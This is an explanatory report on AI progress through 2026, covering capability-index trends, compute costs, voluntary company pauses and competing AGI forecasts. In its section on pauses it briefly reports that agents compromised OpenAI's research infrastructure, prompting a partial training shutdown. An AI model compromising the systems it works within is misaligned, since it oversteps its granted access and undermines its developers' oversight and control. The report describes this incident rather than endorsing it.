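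Anthropic's case looks stronger. Naam cites METR's estimate that the company's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, which METR credits mostly to AI help. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up. The cause matters if money runs short, because AI help with research could partly replace growth in spending, but a speed-up that came from that growth would end with it.

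Agents' help uses compute, so a compute shortage would limit it too. According to OpenAI, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September.

Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", as the cheap increases in reinforcement learning run out. The index had shown no slowing by November 2026, but 2027 had not yet begun. A slowdown could also take a while to show. If the best score rose by only six points a year from Fable 5.2's 174, it would be about 181 at the end of 2027, three points below the current trend line, which is within the normal scatter.

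### Pauses that companies chose

AI companies slowed some of their work in 2026 for reasons other than technical limits. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI shut down part of its training system on 20 July after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release stayed paused for two weeks. In September, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called that month for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, Fortune reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed in the autumn with a second essay on pacing AI development that set out what legislation should contain (Zvi, *AI #197*).

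At 14 points a year, a two-week pause would hold the index back by about half a point, too little to notice. A year-long pause, or a decision to keep the best models private, would look exactly like a technical plateau on a public chart. Gains per unit of compute would differ, however. Larger models would improve little at a technical limit, whereas companies resuming after a pause would get about the same gains per dollar as before. Outsiders can tell the two apart only if companies disclose figures such as perplexity for models they haven't released.

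### What forecasters expect

Forecasts for AGI differ by decades, partly because forecasters define it differently.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has forecast some of the fastest progress. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had AI completing software tasks that take people months by late 2026, and tasks that take more than a year by the end of 2027. Even the work week reported for GPT-6 Astra is far shorter than either, and the group has since revised its forecasts. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Starting from 16 hours in the spring of 2026, that pace would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in the second half of 2028. This would be on clean tasks with a 50% success rate, which is a long way from replacing a software team. OpenAI is aiming for an automated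 AI researcher by March 2028, but that is a target rather than a forecast.

In July 2026, the community on the forecasting site Metaculus estimated that "weakly general AI" would arrive in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The first requires a single system to do well on a set of tests that includes a university entrance exam and an old video game. The second also requires the system to hold a long conversation that experts can't tell from one with a person, solve difficult programming problems, and assemble a model car. Neither requires anything like years of reliable work on a large program, so both milestones could be reached while firms still employed senior engineers to check the code.

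The Forecasting Research Institute set a much higher standard for AGI in a survey from April and May 2026. A system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. The institute also noted that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. These dates depend on the last occupation in which AI meets the standard, so expert-level code could come decades earlier.

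LeCun's forecast is about the method rather than the date. In September 2026 he still maintained that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, which by his standard includes understanding the physical world. RoboDojo, where a model controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, is a small test of this view. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on it, against 27.6% for its predecessor, and beat most systems built for robots. These are Anthropic's figures for a simulation, but if LeCun is right, progress on such tasks should be slow.
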